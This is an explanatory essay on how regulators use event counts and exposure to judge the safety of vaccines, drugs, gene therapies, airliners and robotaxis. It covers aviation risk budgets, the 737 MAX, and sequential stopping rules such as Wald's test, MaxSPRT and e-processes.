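Vaccines for healthy infants show why 1,500 people may be far too few. In August 1998 the FDA approved RotaShield, the first US vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. The concern was intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. In trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had this condition, compared with 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants. The rate was about twice as high in the vaccinated group, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

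In July 1999, after 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants, American health authorities recommended suspending use of the RotaShield vaccine. Infants had received roughly 1.5 million doses by then. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Later estimates put the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, the trials before approval would have included, on average, only one case caused by the vaccine.

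Merck tested a successor, RotaTeq, in nearly 70,000 infants, half of whom received a placebo. The rule of three helps explain the trial's size. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 vaccinated infants without a case, and a control group of the same size doubles the total. None of the 34,000 infants who received RotaTeq had intussusception within 42 days of the first dose, the period that had been most dangerous with RotaShield. If the risk had been 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no cases would have been only 3%.

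Across all three doses, the trial found six cases in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group. The 95% interval for the relative risk ran from 0.4 to 6.4, so even this trial could not rule out a sixfold increase in risk. The FDA approved RotaTeq in 2006, and much wider use eventually revealed a small risk. American health authorities now estimate that rotavirus vaccines cause one case of intussusception for every 20,000 to 100,000 vaccinated infants. At a rate of 1 in 50,000, the trial's vaccine group would have had 0.7 extra cases on average. Authorities continue to recommend the vaccines because the vaccines prevent far more serious illness than they cause.

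### A limit that tightened after approval

Heart attacks and strokes are already common among people with type 2 diabetes, so researchers couldn't tell from any single event whether a diabetes drug had caused it. In 2007 an analysis linked the widely used diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks. The following year the FDA recommended limits on relative risk for new diabetes drugs, which is the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on the new drug divided by the rate in a control group.

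The limits in the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) applied to the upper end of the 95% confidence interval:

| Upper end of the interval before approval | What followed |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | The company needed a further safety trial before applying |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Approval was possible, but the company generally had to run another trial afterwards to get below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Approval was possible, generally without a further heart trial |

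Passing the first limit didn't guarantee approval. The FDA wrote that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8. It also asked that trials include patients at high risk of heart problems, such as older people and those with kidney disease. An independent committee was to classify heart events without knowing which drug each patient had taken.

The amount of evidence needed for each limit depends on the total number of heart events. In a trial with two equal groups, the number needed to get the upper end below a limit R is roughly

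events = 4 × ((1.96 + 1.28) / ln R)²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and the 1.28 gives a drug with no effect on the heart a 90% chance of passing. A limit of 1.8 requires about 122 events, and a limit of 1.3 requires about 610. If 2% of patients have such an event each year, collecting that many events takes about 6,100 and 30,500 patient-years, respectively. The rule therefore let companies sell a drug after collecting about a fifth of the evidence they would eventually need.

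This resembles a risk budget because the limit tightened as more people took the drug, but it didn't cap the number of people harmed. The possible increase in risk fell from 80% to 30%, a factor of 2.7. If use grew tenfold in the meantime, the possible number of extra heart events would still have almost quadrupled.

By 2020 companies had completed many of these trials. The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft guideline that replaced the 2008 rule, reports that none found an increased risk of heart problems caused by blocked blood flow, and that some drugs reduced the risk of cardiovascular events. Such results led the FDA to approve Jardiance and Victoza for reducing cardiovascular risk as well as blood sugar, according to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*. One trial did find more hospital admissions for heart failure among patients on another drug,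 saxagliptin. Those admissions were outside the main set of events that the rule limited.

The FDA's advisers concluded that further requirements after approval should depend on warning signs for the particular drug instead of applying to every drug. The 2020 draft dropped the limits on relative risk and set minimum amounts of exposure:

- at least 4,000 patient-years in the final phase of trials
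- at least 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years
- at least 1,200 patients who are over 65 or have established heart disease or moderate to severe kidney disease, with a separate minimum for each group.

With 1,500 patients treated for a year, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.2%, one-fifteenth of the 3% under ICH E1. But the new minimum provides weaker evidence about heart attacks than the old rule eventually required. If 2% of patients have a heart event each year, 4,000 patient-years on the drug and as many in a control group would produce about 160 events, which is enough to test for a relative risk of 1.8 but far fewer than the 610 needed for 1.3.

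Relaxing the rule seems reasonable after a decade of mostly reassuring results, because those results are evidence about similar new drugs. They are weaker evidence about a diabetes drug that works in an entirely new way. The trials also had value beyond their original purpose, since without them doctors might have taken much longer to learn that some of the drugs protect the heart.

### Deaths in a small group of patients

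Rare diseases leave regulators with far less evidence. Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles, mostly in boys. The FDA approved Sarepta's gene therapy for it, Elevidys, in 2023 and extended the approval in 2024 to patients who could no longer walk. According to the FDA, the main trial enrolled 125 children aged 4 to 7 and did not show a statistically significant benefit on its primary measure of movement. Another trial, with 48 people and no control group, gave the therapy to only 8 patients who could not walk. Even if none of the eight had been harmed, a death rate as high as 31% would have remained possible.

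In March and June 2025, Sarepta reported that two patients who could not walk had died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Sarepta stops shipments of Elevidys for non-ambulatory DMD patients* reports that more than 900 patients had received the therapy, about 150 of whom could not walk. The death rate from liver failure was about 0.2% across all patients but 1.3% among those who could not walk, with a 95% upper bound of about 4% for that group. If the risk had been the same for everyone, the chance of both deaths occurring in the smaller group would have been only about 3%.

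Less severe liver injuries gave a weaker warning of this difference. Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta shares more Elevidys safety data* reports that 5.8% of 552 American patients who could walk were hospitalized with acute liver injury, compared with 8.4% of 107 who could not. The second figure is only nine patients, and about six would have been expected at the first group's rate, so chance could explain the gap.

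Sources also disagree about the number of deaths. BioSpace's *Sarepta provides new Elevidys safety data, reveals zero ambulatory deaths* attributes three to Elevidys, while the FDA counts two. According to Fierce Pharma, a third patient died after receiving an experimental drug that used the same gene therapy technology. That death doesn't belong in the death rate for Elevidys, but it is relevant to the drug's risk because the two products may share a cause of failure.

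In June 2025, Sarepta stopped shipping its therapy for patients who could not walk. In November, the FDA (2025) kept the therapy on the market but removed these patients from its approved use and required a study that follows 200 patients for at least a year. Patients who can walk may still receive the therapy, but the label carries the agency's strongest warning, and the FDA advises weekly liver tests for at least three months.

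To resume sales, Sarepta (2025) planned a small trial that would give Elevidys to about 25 patients who could not walk, together with sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. Sarepta (2026) expected to finish enrolment by the end of 2026 and to have 12-week results in early 2027. If sirolimus did nothing and the death rate stayed at 1.3%, there would still be a 71% chance of no deaths among 25 patients. If the rate of liver injury also stayed the same, there would be an 11% chance that no one was admitted to hospital for it. A trial with no deaths or admissions would therefore be encouraging, but the FDA would need blood tests and other evidence about how the treatment works to justify resuming sales.

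### What trials have that public rollouts lack

People in a drug trial have agreed to take part. Under the Royal Statistical Society's standard, researchers should tell volunteers everything about the design except which treatment each person will get. The TGN1412 trial seems to have fallen short of this standard, because as far as the society knew, nobody had explicitly told the men that only two of the eight would receive a placebo. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a robotaxi hasn't agreed to take part in its rollout, and this affects how much risk the rollout may fairly impose.

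Many drug trials also have a control group. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the new treatment, so the two groups differ systematically only in the treatment. In RotaTeq's trial, six cases of intussusception in the vaccine group were unremarkable because there were five in the placebo group. For Waymo's cars, researchers had to construct a comparison from police records. A robotaxi company could install an update in a random half of its fleet, but that would compare two versions of the software, not robotaxis with human drivers.

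A drug stays largely the same while people test it. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline for early trials, the material researchers test in animals should be representative of what they give to people. Changes to the trial beyond limits set in advance need a formal amendment. Results from the 1,500 patients who take the drug before approval can therefore count as evidence about the product doctors later prescribe. A company that updates its software every few weeks would need some other reason to treat last month's use as evidence about the current version.

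## How does aviation decide what flying experience permits?

Airliner designs, like drugs, change slowly, so regulators can treat years of flying as evidence about one product. But they must approve a new airliner before it carries passengers, and the failure rates they require are far too low to measure in test flights. They use flying experience mainly for later decisions, such as how far from an airport an aircraft may fly and how long it may keep flying with a known defect.

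### The one-in-a-billion target

Regulators generally require that any failure able to destroy an airliner happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, this limit comes from British regulators who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused 10% of them. So they wanted system faults to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours.

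Adding up the probabilities of every dangerous fault turned out to be impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 failure conditions (such as the loss of all flight controls) that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share:

10^−6 × 0.1 / 100 = 10^−9 per flight hour

Older guidance from the JAA, a former association of European regulators, described the figure of 100 as "assumed, arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 300 such failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, system faults would destroy it three times as often as the regulators intended.

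Less severe failures have larger allowances:

| Severity class | Example of the effect | Allowed per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

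This resembles Warg and colleagues' quantitative risk norm for automated cars, but their norm caps the total in each severity class, while aviation caps each failure condition separately. The FAA also says its numbers are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

### Calculating instead of testing

Demonstrating the catastrophic limit in flight would take three billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three, so manufacturers argue from the design instead. They must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft would survive. With rare exceptions, a catastrophe must therefore require at least two failures, and engineers can multiply their probabilities if the failures are independent.

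In one of the FAA's examples, a part fails once in 10 million hours. Its backup fails four times in a million hours, but nobody notices until mechanics check it, every 1,000 hours. On a 2.5-hour flight, the part has a 2.5 in 10 million chance of failing. By the end of the 1,000 hours, there is a 0.4% chance that the backup has failed. Multiplying the two gives a one in a billion chance of losing both on the last flight before the check.

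The FAA would still reject this design, because it wants the chance of such a hidden failure to be at most 1 in 1,000. Checking the backup every 250 hours would meet that limit. The checks shorten the time the aircraft could fly without a working backup, though they make neither part more reliable.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, an assumption Butler and Finelli questioned for software. The FAA expects engineers to look for single causes that could disable both parts, such as a fire, a leak or a maintenance error. For complex electronics and software, it also relies on checks of how the developers worked, because a calculation based on parts wearing out can miss a design mistake. A calculated rate below one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur.

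Manufacturers often lack good data on failure rates for new kinds of systems. The FAA advises them to build in extra caution, for example by scheduling more frequent checks, and lets them use later service records to justify checking less often.

### Twin-engine aircraft over the ocean

A twin-engine airliner that loses an engine has to reach an airport using the remaining one. Under the US rules described by the FAA (2008), a twin needs special approval if its planned route goes more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at the speed it can fly on one engine. For passenger aircraft with three or four engines, the threshold is 180 minutes. The rules for going further are called ETOPS, short for extended operations.

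The maximum number of minutes from an airport defines a plane's operating domain, which regulators widened in steps. In 1985 the FAA allowed 120 minutes, according to EncycloReader, a copy of Wikipedia. That February, Trans World Airlines flew a twin-engine Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris under the new limit. The 767 burned about 3.2 tonnes less fuel an hour than the three-engine TriStar on the same route, so the airline was willing to spend $2.6 million on each 767 to meet the requirements. The FAA added a 180-minute level in 1988 and later allowed the Boeing 777 up to 207 minutes on some North Pacific routes.

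Regulators base these permissions on how often engines shut down in flight. To qualify through service experience, a combination of airframe and engine must have accumulated at least 250,000 engine-hours across the world fleet, according to the FAA. The FAA may accept fewer if, for example, the manufacturer has relevant experience with another aircraft. The average shutdown rate over 12 months must also be low enough for the diversion time. The table combines these requirements with the shutdown rates that a fleet must maintain afterwards, which are listed on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations.

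| Permitted diversion time | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours at that rate | Rough risk of losing both engines, per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes, at first approval | 0.05 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 120 minutes, after airlines make the required fixes | 0.02 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 207 minutes, North Pacific | 0.02 | 5 | 2.8 |
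| 240 minutes, as an example of approval beyond 180 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The last column comes from a simple calculation. If each engine shuts down at a rate r per hour, one of the two will do so at a rate of 2r. The other must then keep running for the diversion time T, and the chance that it fails is about rT. So

risk of losing both engines per flight hour ≈ 2r × rT = 2r²T

For 180 minutes, r is 0.00002 and T is 3 hours, which gives 2.4 in a billion. The FAA's limit for catastrophic failures is "on the order of" one in a billion, and the agency accepts up to about three times that, so every row except the first would qualify. The calculation overstates the risk by treating every shutdown as if it happened at the furthest point from an airport. It also assumes that the engines fail independently, which understates the risk because contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake could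 stop both.

Because r is squared, halving the shutdown rate cuts the risk to a quarter. A modest improvement in engines can therefore justify a much longer diversion time. Shutdowns are also common enough to count. Defense Daily calculated that, at a rate of 0.01, a twin on eight-hour flights would have a shutdown about once every 6,200 flights. Regulators can learn about a very rare catastrophe from a fairly common minor event because they understand how one could lead to the other. Robotaxi companies have no such calculation for most near misses.

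Even so, 250,000 engine-hours is not much evidence. A fleet with five shutdowns in that time would have a rate of exactly 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, but the 95% upper confidence bound would be 0.042. The rules compare the average with the limit without accounting for this uncertainty, so a fleet could qualify partly by luck. This is less serious because the fleet must maintain the rate afterwards, and the evidence improves as it flies more.

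#### Approval from the first day

Waiting for a fleet to accumulate hours was expensive for manufacturers, who wanted to sell aircraft that could cross an ocean from the start. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 with approval for 180 minutes. The GCAA, the aviation regulator of the United Arab Emirates, likewise considers 180-minute approval feasible for a new aircraft if the manufacturer completes every part of an agreed plan. It can also accept other evidence of readiness from an airline with little experience of such flights.

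For a new aircraft, design work and testing replace the accumulated hours. The manufacturer studies what caused shutdowns on earlier aircraft and shows how the new design prevents them. Under US rules, the engine must also complete at least 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, and test pilots must fly diversions with one engine shut down. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) adds a system for reporting, tracking and resolving problems.

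The 3,000 simulated flights could not justify approval on their own. Even if the engine completed all of them without a shutdown, the rule of three would still allow a shutdown rate as high as one in 1,000 flights. At the 180-minute limit, an engine may shut down only about once in 6,250 eight-hour flights. Approval also depends on confidence in the engineering, which is similar to the prior belief that Bishop and colleagues require before a system's first use. For a jet engine, the long service records of its predecessors support that confidence.

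### Time limits for known defects

Any aircraft type can turn out to have an unforeseen defect. Grounding the fleet ends the danger at once but leaves the public without flights, so regulators often let aircraft keep flying while airlines install a fix. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a lifetime risk budget for each aircraft to calculate how long this may last.

The agency starts from the same limit as the Concorde regulators, one catastrophe in 10 million hours from all faults in the aircraft. For a typical airliner that flies 60,000 hours in its life, this comes to a 0.6% chance of a catastrophe. EASA sets aside a quarter of that for unforeseen defects and assumes that ten will arise, which leaves each defect with

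60,000 × 10^−7 × 1/4 × 1/10 = 0.00015

or 1.5 chances in 10,000. Dividing this allowance by the extra risk per hour gives the time available to fix the defect. EASA converts hours to dates by assuming that an aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year.

| Extra catastrophes per flight hour | Average flying time allowed | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 million | 3,000 hours | 12 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 hours | 6 months |
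| 5 in 10 million | 300 hours | 6 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 150 hours | 3 weeks |

An aircraft with a 1-in-10-million defect uses half its allowance for that defect in three months. If mechanics fix the defect then, the other half is left unused. An aircraft that has twenty such defects in its life instead of ten, and flies with each for the full time allowed, uses twice its reserve.

On its own, this formula would permit a very high risk for a few hours, which would be unfair to the passengers on those flights. EASA therefore sets a cut-off at two catastrophes per million hours, above which the aircraft may make only specially authorised flights, such as returning to base empty. Across the whole fleet, the chance that the defect destroys any aircraft before the fix is complete must also not exceed 10%. If every aircraft uses its full 1.5 chances in 10,000, the fleet reaches that limit at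 about 670 aircraft. For a fleet of 2,000 with a 1-in-10-million defect, this limit would cut the average time from six months to two.

Before using the formula, the manufacturer must reduce the risk as far as it can, for instance through inspections, extra crew drills or restrictions on routes. It may not make the remaining risk look smaller by averaging in aircraft it knows to be unaffected. EASA regards the times the formula produces as maximums and doesn't want companies to use them to delay a fix they could easily make sooner.

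### The 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used only one sensor, so a single failure was enough to trigger it, and Boeing relied on the pilots to stop it. On this flight the sensor was faulty, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

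On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to recover. The order did not mention MCAS, FlightGlobal reports. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the crashes describes a risk estimate that FAA staff completed on 3 December. The staff expected 4,800 of the aircraft to be built and assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly if the fault recurred. They projected 15.4 more crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if the software stayed the same, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

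The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. The estimate of 15 crashes was a raw count over decades of flying without a fix, so it does not show that the agency knowingly accepted that many. The FAA's head told CNBC that the estimate was meant to help decide how quickly to require a fix.

If each aircraft flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 288 million hours, so the estimated 15.4 crashes amount to about 5.3 per 100 million hours. That is 53 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition, yet the formula in EASA's guidance would still have allowed an average of 11 months to fix the problem, and a fix in July would have fallen within that period.

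This result depends heavily on the assumption about the pilots. The table recalculates it for higher shares of crews who fail, with a fleet of 387 aircraft (its size in March 2019) and a fix after eight months:

| Crews who fail to respond correctly | Crashes per 100 million hours | Average time allowed for the fix | Chance of a crash within eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the FAA's assumption) | 5.3 | 11 months | 4% |
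| 3% | 16 | less than 4 months | 12% |
| 10% | 53 | 5 weeks | 34% |
| 40% | 214 | none | 81% |

At 3%, the plan would have exceeded both the time limit and the 10% limit for the fleet. The FAA had little basis for distinguishing 1% from 3%. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the agency expected 99 crews in 100 to react successfully within 10 seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds and found the result "catastrophic". One test can't establish a failure rate, but this one should have prompted more. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about it. Before the Lion Air crash, Boeing had not told airline pilots that MCAS existed. In its current guidance, the FAA says it doesn't consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible.

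Use of the aircraft also grew while the defect remained. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more in the five months after the first crash, bringing the fleet to 387. EASA's formula would not have prevented this, because each new aircraft comes with its own allowance and only the fleet-wide limit restricts growth.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS again responded to faulty sensor data. The two crashes killed 346 people. Under the FAA's assumptions, the chance of a crash between its December estimate and 10 March was about 1.4%. The chance would have been about 43% if 40% of crews had been unable to respond correctly. The FAA completed another risk estimate on 12 March and grounded the aircraft the next day.

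Reviewers later disagreed about how much of this was a failure to follow the rules. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's steps after the crashes followed its risk assessment process, though HSToday reports that the inspector general also identified areas for improvement. But the process itself was part of the problem. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that FAA analysts sometimes varied one assumption at a time but never compared the full range of uncertainty with the agency's risk thresholds. It recommended a written procedure for taking that uncertainty into account. A regulator could, for instance, require a plan to stay within the limits even if three times as many crews failed as expected, a condition the MAX plan would not have met.

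By the time it was grounded, the 737 MAX had had roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights. The rate for the previous 737 model was one per 10 million, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Two crashes are too few to show that the MAX's true rate was 20 times as high, but if it had been as safe as its predecessor, the chance of two or more crashes in a million flights would have been only about 1 in 200.

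If these flights lasted two hours on average, two accidents per million flights is one per million hours, half of EASA's cut-off for grounding. EASA's guidance is based on a rate of one fatal accident per million hours from all causes. Flying has since become much safer in many countries. In the decade before the MAX hearings, US airlines had one passenger death in more than 90 million flights, according to the House Transportation Committee (2019). EASA would now have to set the cut-off far lower to keep it at about twice the risk from all other causes.

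## When should observed harm stop a rollout?

EASA's formula limits how long aircraft may fly with a known defect. A rollout also needs a rule for the earlier period, when harmful events are occurring and nobody knows whether they are bad luck or a sign of danger. A stopping boundary is a rule that sets in advance, for each amount of exposure, the number of events at which the rollout pauses.

### Checking too often and waiting too long

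Suppose a company tests every week whether its harm rate exceeds the incumbent baseline, and pauses if the result is significant at the usual 5% level. Each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the company tests each week's events separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Testing the running total lowers that chance, because successive totals share most of their data. But for measurements that follow a bell curve, it is still about 19% after ten evenly spaced checks and 32% after fifty, and it keeps rising as the checks continue.

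*Who Drifted* (2026) demonstrates the problem in systems where one AI model grades another's output. An ordinary test, repeated on a moving window of results, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

The company could instead check only once, after collecting more data. To have an 80% chance of catching a doubled harm rate, it would have to wait until the baseline predicted about nine events. If the rate had doubled, about 18 events would have happened by then, nine more than the baseline predicted. If the company accepted only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it would have to wait longer, and the excess would rise to about 22. If the events are deaths, that means about 13 more excess deaths before the check.

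### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to check continuously without losing control of false alarms. His test compares two explanations of the record. Let E be the number of events that the baseline predicts for the exposure so far, and k the number that have happened. Under the Poisson formula, the chance of k events is

at the baseline rate: e^(−E) × E^k / k!

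at r times the baseline rate: e^(−rE) × (rE)^k / k!

Dividing the second line by the first gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the higher rate explains the record:

likelihood ratio = r^k × e^(−(r−1)E)

Each event multiplies the ratio by r, and exposure without an event shrinks it. The rollout pauses if the ratio rises to an upper limit, and the technology passes the test if the ratio falls to a lower limit.

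Suppose the company wants to detect a doubled rate, with 5% false alarms and 20% misses. Wald's upper limit is 0.80/0.05 = 16. Every record that reaches it is at least 16 times as likely under the doubled rate as under the baseline. A technology with the doubled rate should reach the limit 80% of the time, so one at the baseline rate will reach it at most 80%/16 = 5% of the time. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. Taking logarithms turns the two limits into counts:

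pause if k ≥ (ln 16 + E) / ln 2 = 4 + 1.44E

clear if k ≤ (ln 0.21 + E) / ln 2 = 1.44E − 2.25

| Events the baseline predicts | A single 5% check would flag | Wald's test pauses at | Wald's test clears at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | no count is low enough |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | 4 or fewer |
| 10 | 16 | 19 | 12 or fewer |

In these examples, a test that allows checking at any time requires one to three more events before a pause than a single check does, but it usually finishes earlier. If the rate has doubled, Wald's approximation implies that the test reaches a decision, on average, by the time about five events would be expected at the baseline rate. A single check needs enough exposure to expect nine.

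Clearing a technology means only that its rate of harm is probably not double the baseline. One that is 30% more harmful than the baseline would usually clear, so the lower boundary is better used as a condition for modest growth than as proof of safety.

The human benchmark in Waymo's data is one crash with a serious injury or death in about 4.7 million miles. A robotaxi fleet would pause at six such crashes in that distance, or at 12 in 23 million miles. The national rate is one death in 98 million miles, and the formula could not pause a fleet before its fifth death. A parallel test for a rate ten times as high would pause the fleet sooner, at two deaths in the first 20 million miles. Running both tests raises the total chance of a false alarm unless they split the 5%.

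### Rules in trials and vaccine monitoring

Clinical trials usually have a handful of planned reviews instead of continuous checks. Under an error-spending rule, statisticians treat the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm as a budget and divide it among the reviews. With five reviews, a rule that Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 requires the same strength of evidence to stop the trial each time: a result that chance would produce about 1.6% of the time. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, nearly all of the budget is kept for the end, so the threshold is about five in a million at the first review and about 4% at the last. Keeping the budget for later makes sense when testing whether a treatment works, but an even spread seems better for detecting harm, because early warnings protect more people.

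The RotaTeq vaccine trial had a boundary based on cases of bowel blockage in the vaccine and placebo groups. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* explains that if the vaccine were harmless, about half of all cases within 42 days of a dose should occur in the vaccine group. The statisticians also compared cases within seven days of a dose in the vaccine group with cases within 42 days in the placebo group. Because the seven-day window is shorter, only about 17% of these cases should come from the vaccine group. At a 2.5% threshold, with no cases in the placebo group, six cases in the vaccine group would cross the first boundary, but three would cross the second.

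Once a vaccine is on the market, there is no placebo group and no planned end. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* names two obstacles to using Wald's test here: the investigator must choose in advance how large an increase to look for, and must know the baseline. A modified version called MaxSPRT removes the first obstacle by using whatever increase fits the record best:

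log likelihood ratio = k × ln(k/E) − (k − E), if k is greater than E

Picking the best fit after seeing the data makes false alarms more likely, so statisticians calculate a stricter limit before monitoring starts. If monitoring will end when the baseline predicts ten events, the limit is about 3.47. MaxSPRT then signals at 5 events when the baseline predicted 1, at 12 when it predicted 5 and at 20 when it predicted 10. These counts are close to Wald's. Unlike Wald's test, MaxSPRT can signal on a single event if the baseline predicted no more than about 0.012 events.

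American researchers tried sequential testing on old records of RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine that its maker withdrew in 1999. The test signalled harm after 2,589 doses, whereas infants had received roughly 1.5 million by the time the vaccine was suspended. The method would normally do less well. At the later estimate of one extra case of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, per 10,000 infants, 2,589 doses would cause at most about 0.3 extra cases, so the early signal was partly luck. The researchers also knew which harm to look for.

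*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that when the same programme compared whooping cough vaccines, the older vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier trials had suggested. In the raw data, recorded seizure rates had been changing over time, most likely because the clinics had improved their data collection, and a stopping boundary cannot correct for that kind of drift in the baseline.

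Counts can also shrink, because a case that a doctor reports may later turn out to be something else. According to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, investigators can add events they missed earlier without raising the overall chance of a false alarm, but they need to adjust the boundary if events later drop out.

### Tests that remain valid whenever one stops

Error-spending rules and MaxSPRT both need a plan for how much data will come in, but a newer family of methods, called e-processes, does not. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes them as controlling false alarms without a fixed sample size or error spending.

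An e-process can be understood as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets repeatedly that the harm rate is double the baseline, at odds that are fair if it isn't. After k events, when the baseline predicts E, the gambler has 2^k × e^(−E) dollars, which is Wald's likelihood ratio again. If the harm rate equals the baseline, the gambler's average holdings stay at $1 however long the betting continues, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. A company can therefore pause at a ratio of 20, which still happens at 6, 12 and 19 events when the baseline predicts 1, 5 and 10. The rule has no lower limit or end date, so it suits a product whose use may grow tenfold or stall.

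Researchers have recently applied these methods to AI systems. In *Who Drifted*, an e-process kept false alarms within their limit and detected every change it had enough data to find, whereas a carefully tuned older method missed a subtle change. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors models that predict who will default on a loan. Defaults rise in a recession even if a model still ranks borrowers well, so the test takes the number of defaults each month as given and checks only which borrowers defaulted. A company monitoring AI agents would face a similar problem if a wave of attacks made every agent fail more often.

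A guarantee against false alarms holds only if its assumptions are true. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) ran such tests on real streams of forecasts and got alarms almost constantly. One popular detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold the researchers tried. The automatic response to the alarms also did damage, and the statistical theory doesn't cover how to respond. A company therefore needs to test its alarm on data from a period known to be normal, and to decide beforehand what a pause involves.

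### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

In practice, pauses often begin well before a count would reach such a boundary. By 13 April 2021, clinics had given more than 6.8 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine. American health authorities recommended a pause that day, after six women aged 18 to 48 developed clots in the veins that drain the brain.

If such clots normally affect about 10 people in a million each year, which is within the range of published estimates, we would expect about 2.6 cases among 6.8 million people in the two weeks after vaccination. Wald's boundary at that point is eight, so the count of six alone would not have stopped the rollout.

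The women also had very low levels of platelets, the blood cells that form clots. That combination is extremely rare, and European doctors had just seen it after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology. If only one clot in a hundred normally came with low platelets, the baseline would predict 0.026 cases, and MaxSPRT would signal at the second case. The authorities also had reason to act quickly because doctors usually treat clots with heparin, which could have made this condition worse.

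The pause lasted ten days. By the end, the authorities knew of 15 cases in about 8 million doses, so the apparent rate had risen from 0.9 to 1.9 per million. By the spring of 2022 it was 3.2 per million, with 60 cases and nine deaths. The first estimate was little more than a quarter of the eventual rate because symptoms take time to develop and doctors have to recognise and report them. A stopping boundary should therefore include only exposure that happened long enough ago for its harms to have been reported.

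Vaccination resumed with a warning about the risk, because the authorities judged that the vaccine would still prevent more deaths than it caused. In May 2022 the FDA restricted it mainly to adults who could not or would not take another Covid vaccine. By then alternatives were plentiful, so using this vaccine brought less benefit for the same harm.

### Cruise's suspension

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The California State Assembly lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

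Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles. Human drivers, at the benchmark rate in Waymo's data, would have about one crash with a serious injury or death over that distance, so a single one was unremarkable. The DMV said it suspended Cruise mainly because the cars were not safe for public operation and the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise first showed the agency a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection but had not pointed out the dragging.

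California has since rewritten its rules, and the DMV's *Order to Adopt* lets the department suspend a permit immediately if a company has "misrepresented any information related to safety". This is a sound reason to stop even when the harm rate looks good, because every formula above depends on event counts and exposure, which regulators get largely from the company. If a company reports only half of its serious events, a fleet with six reported events has actually had twelve.

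### Waymo's removal from the freeways

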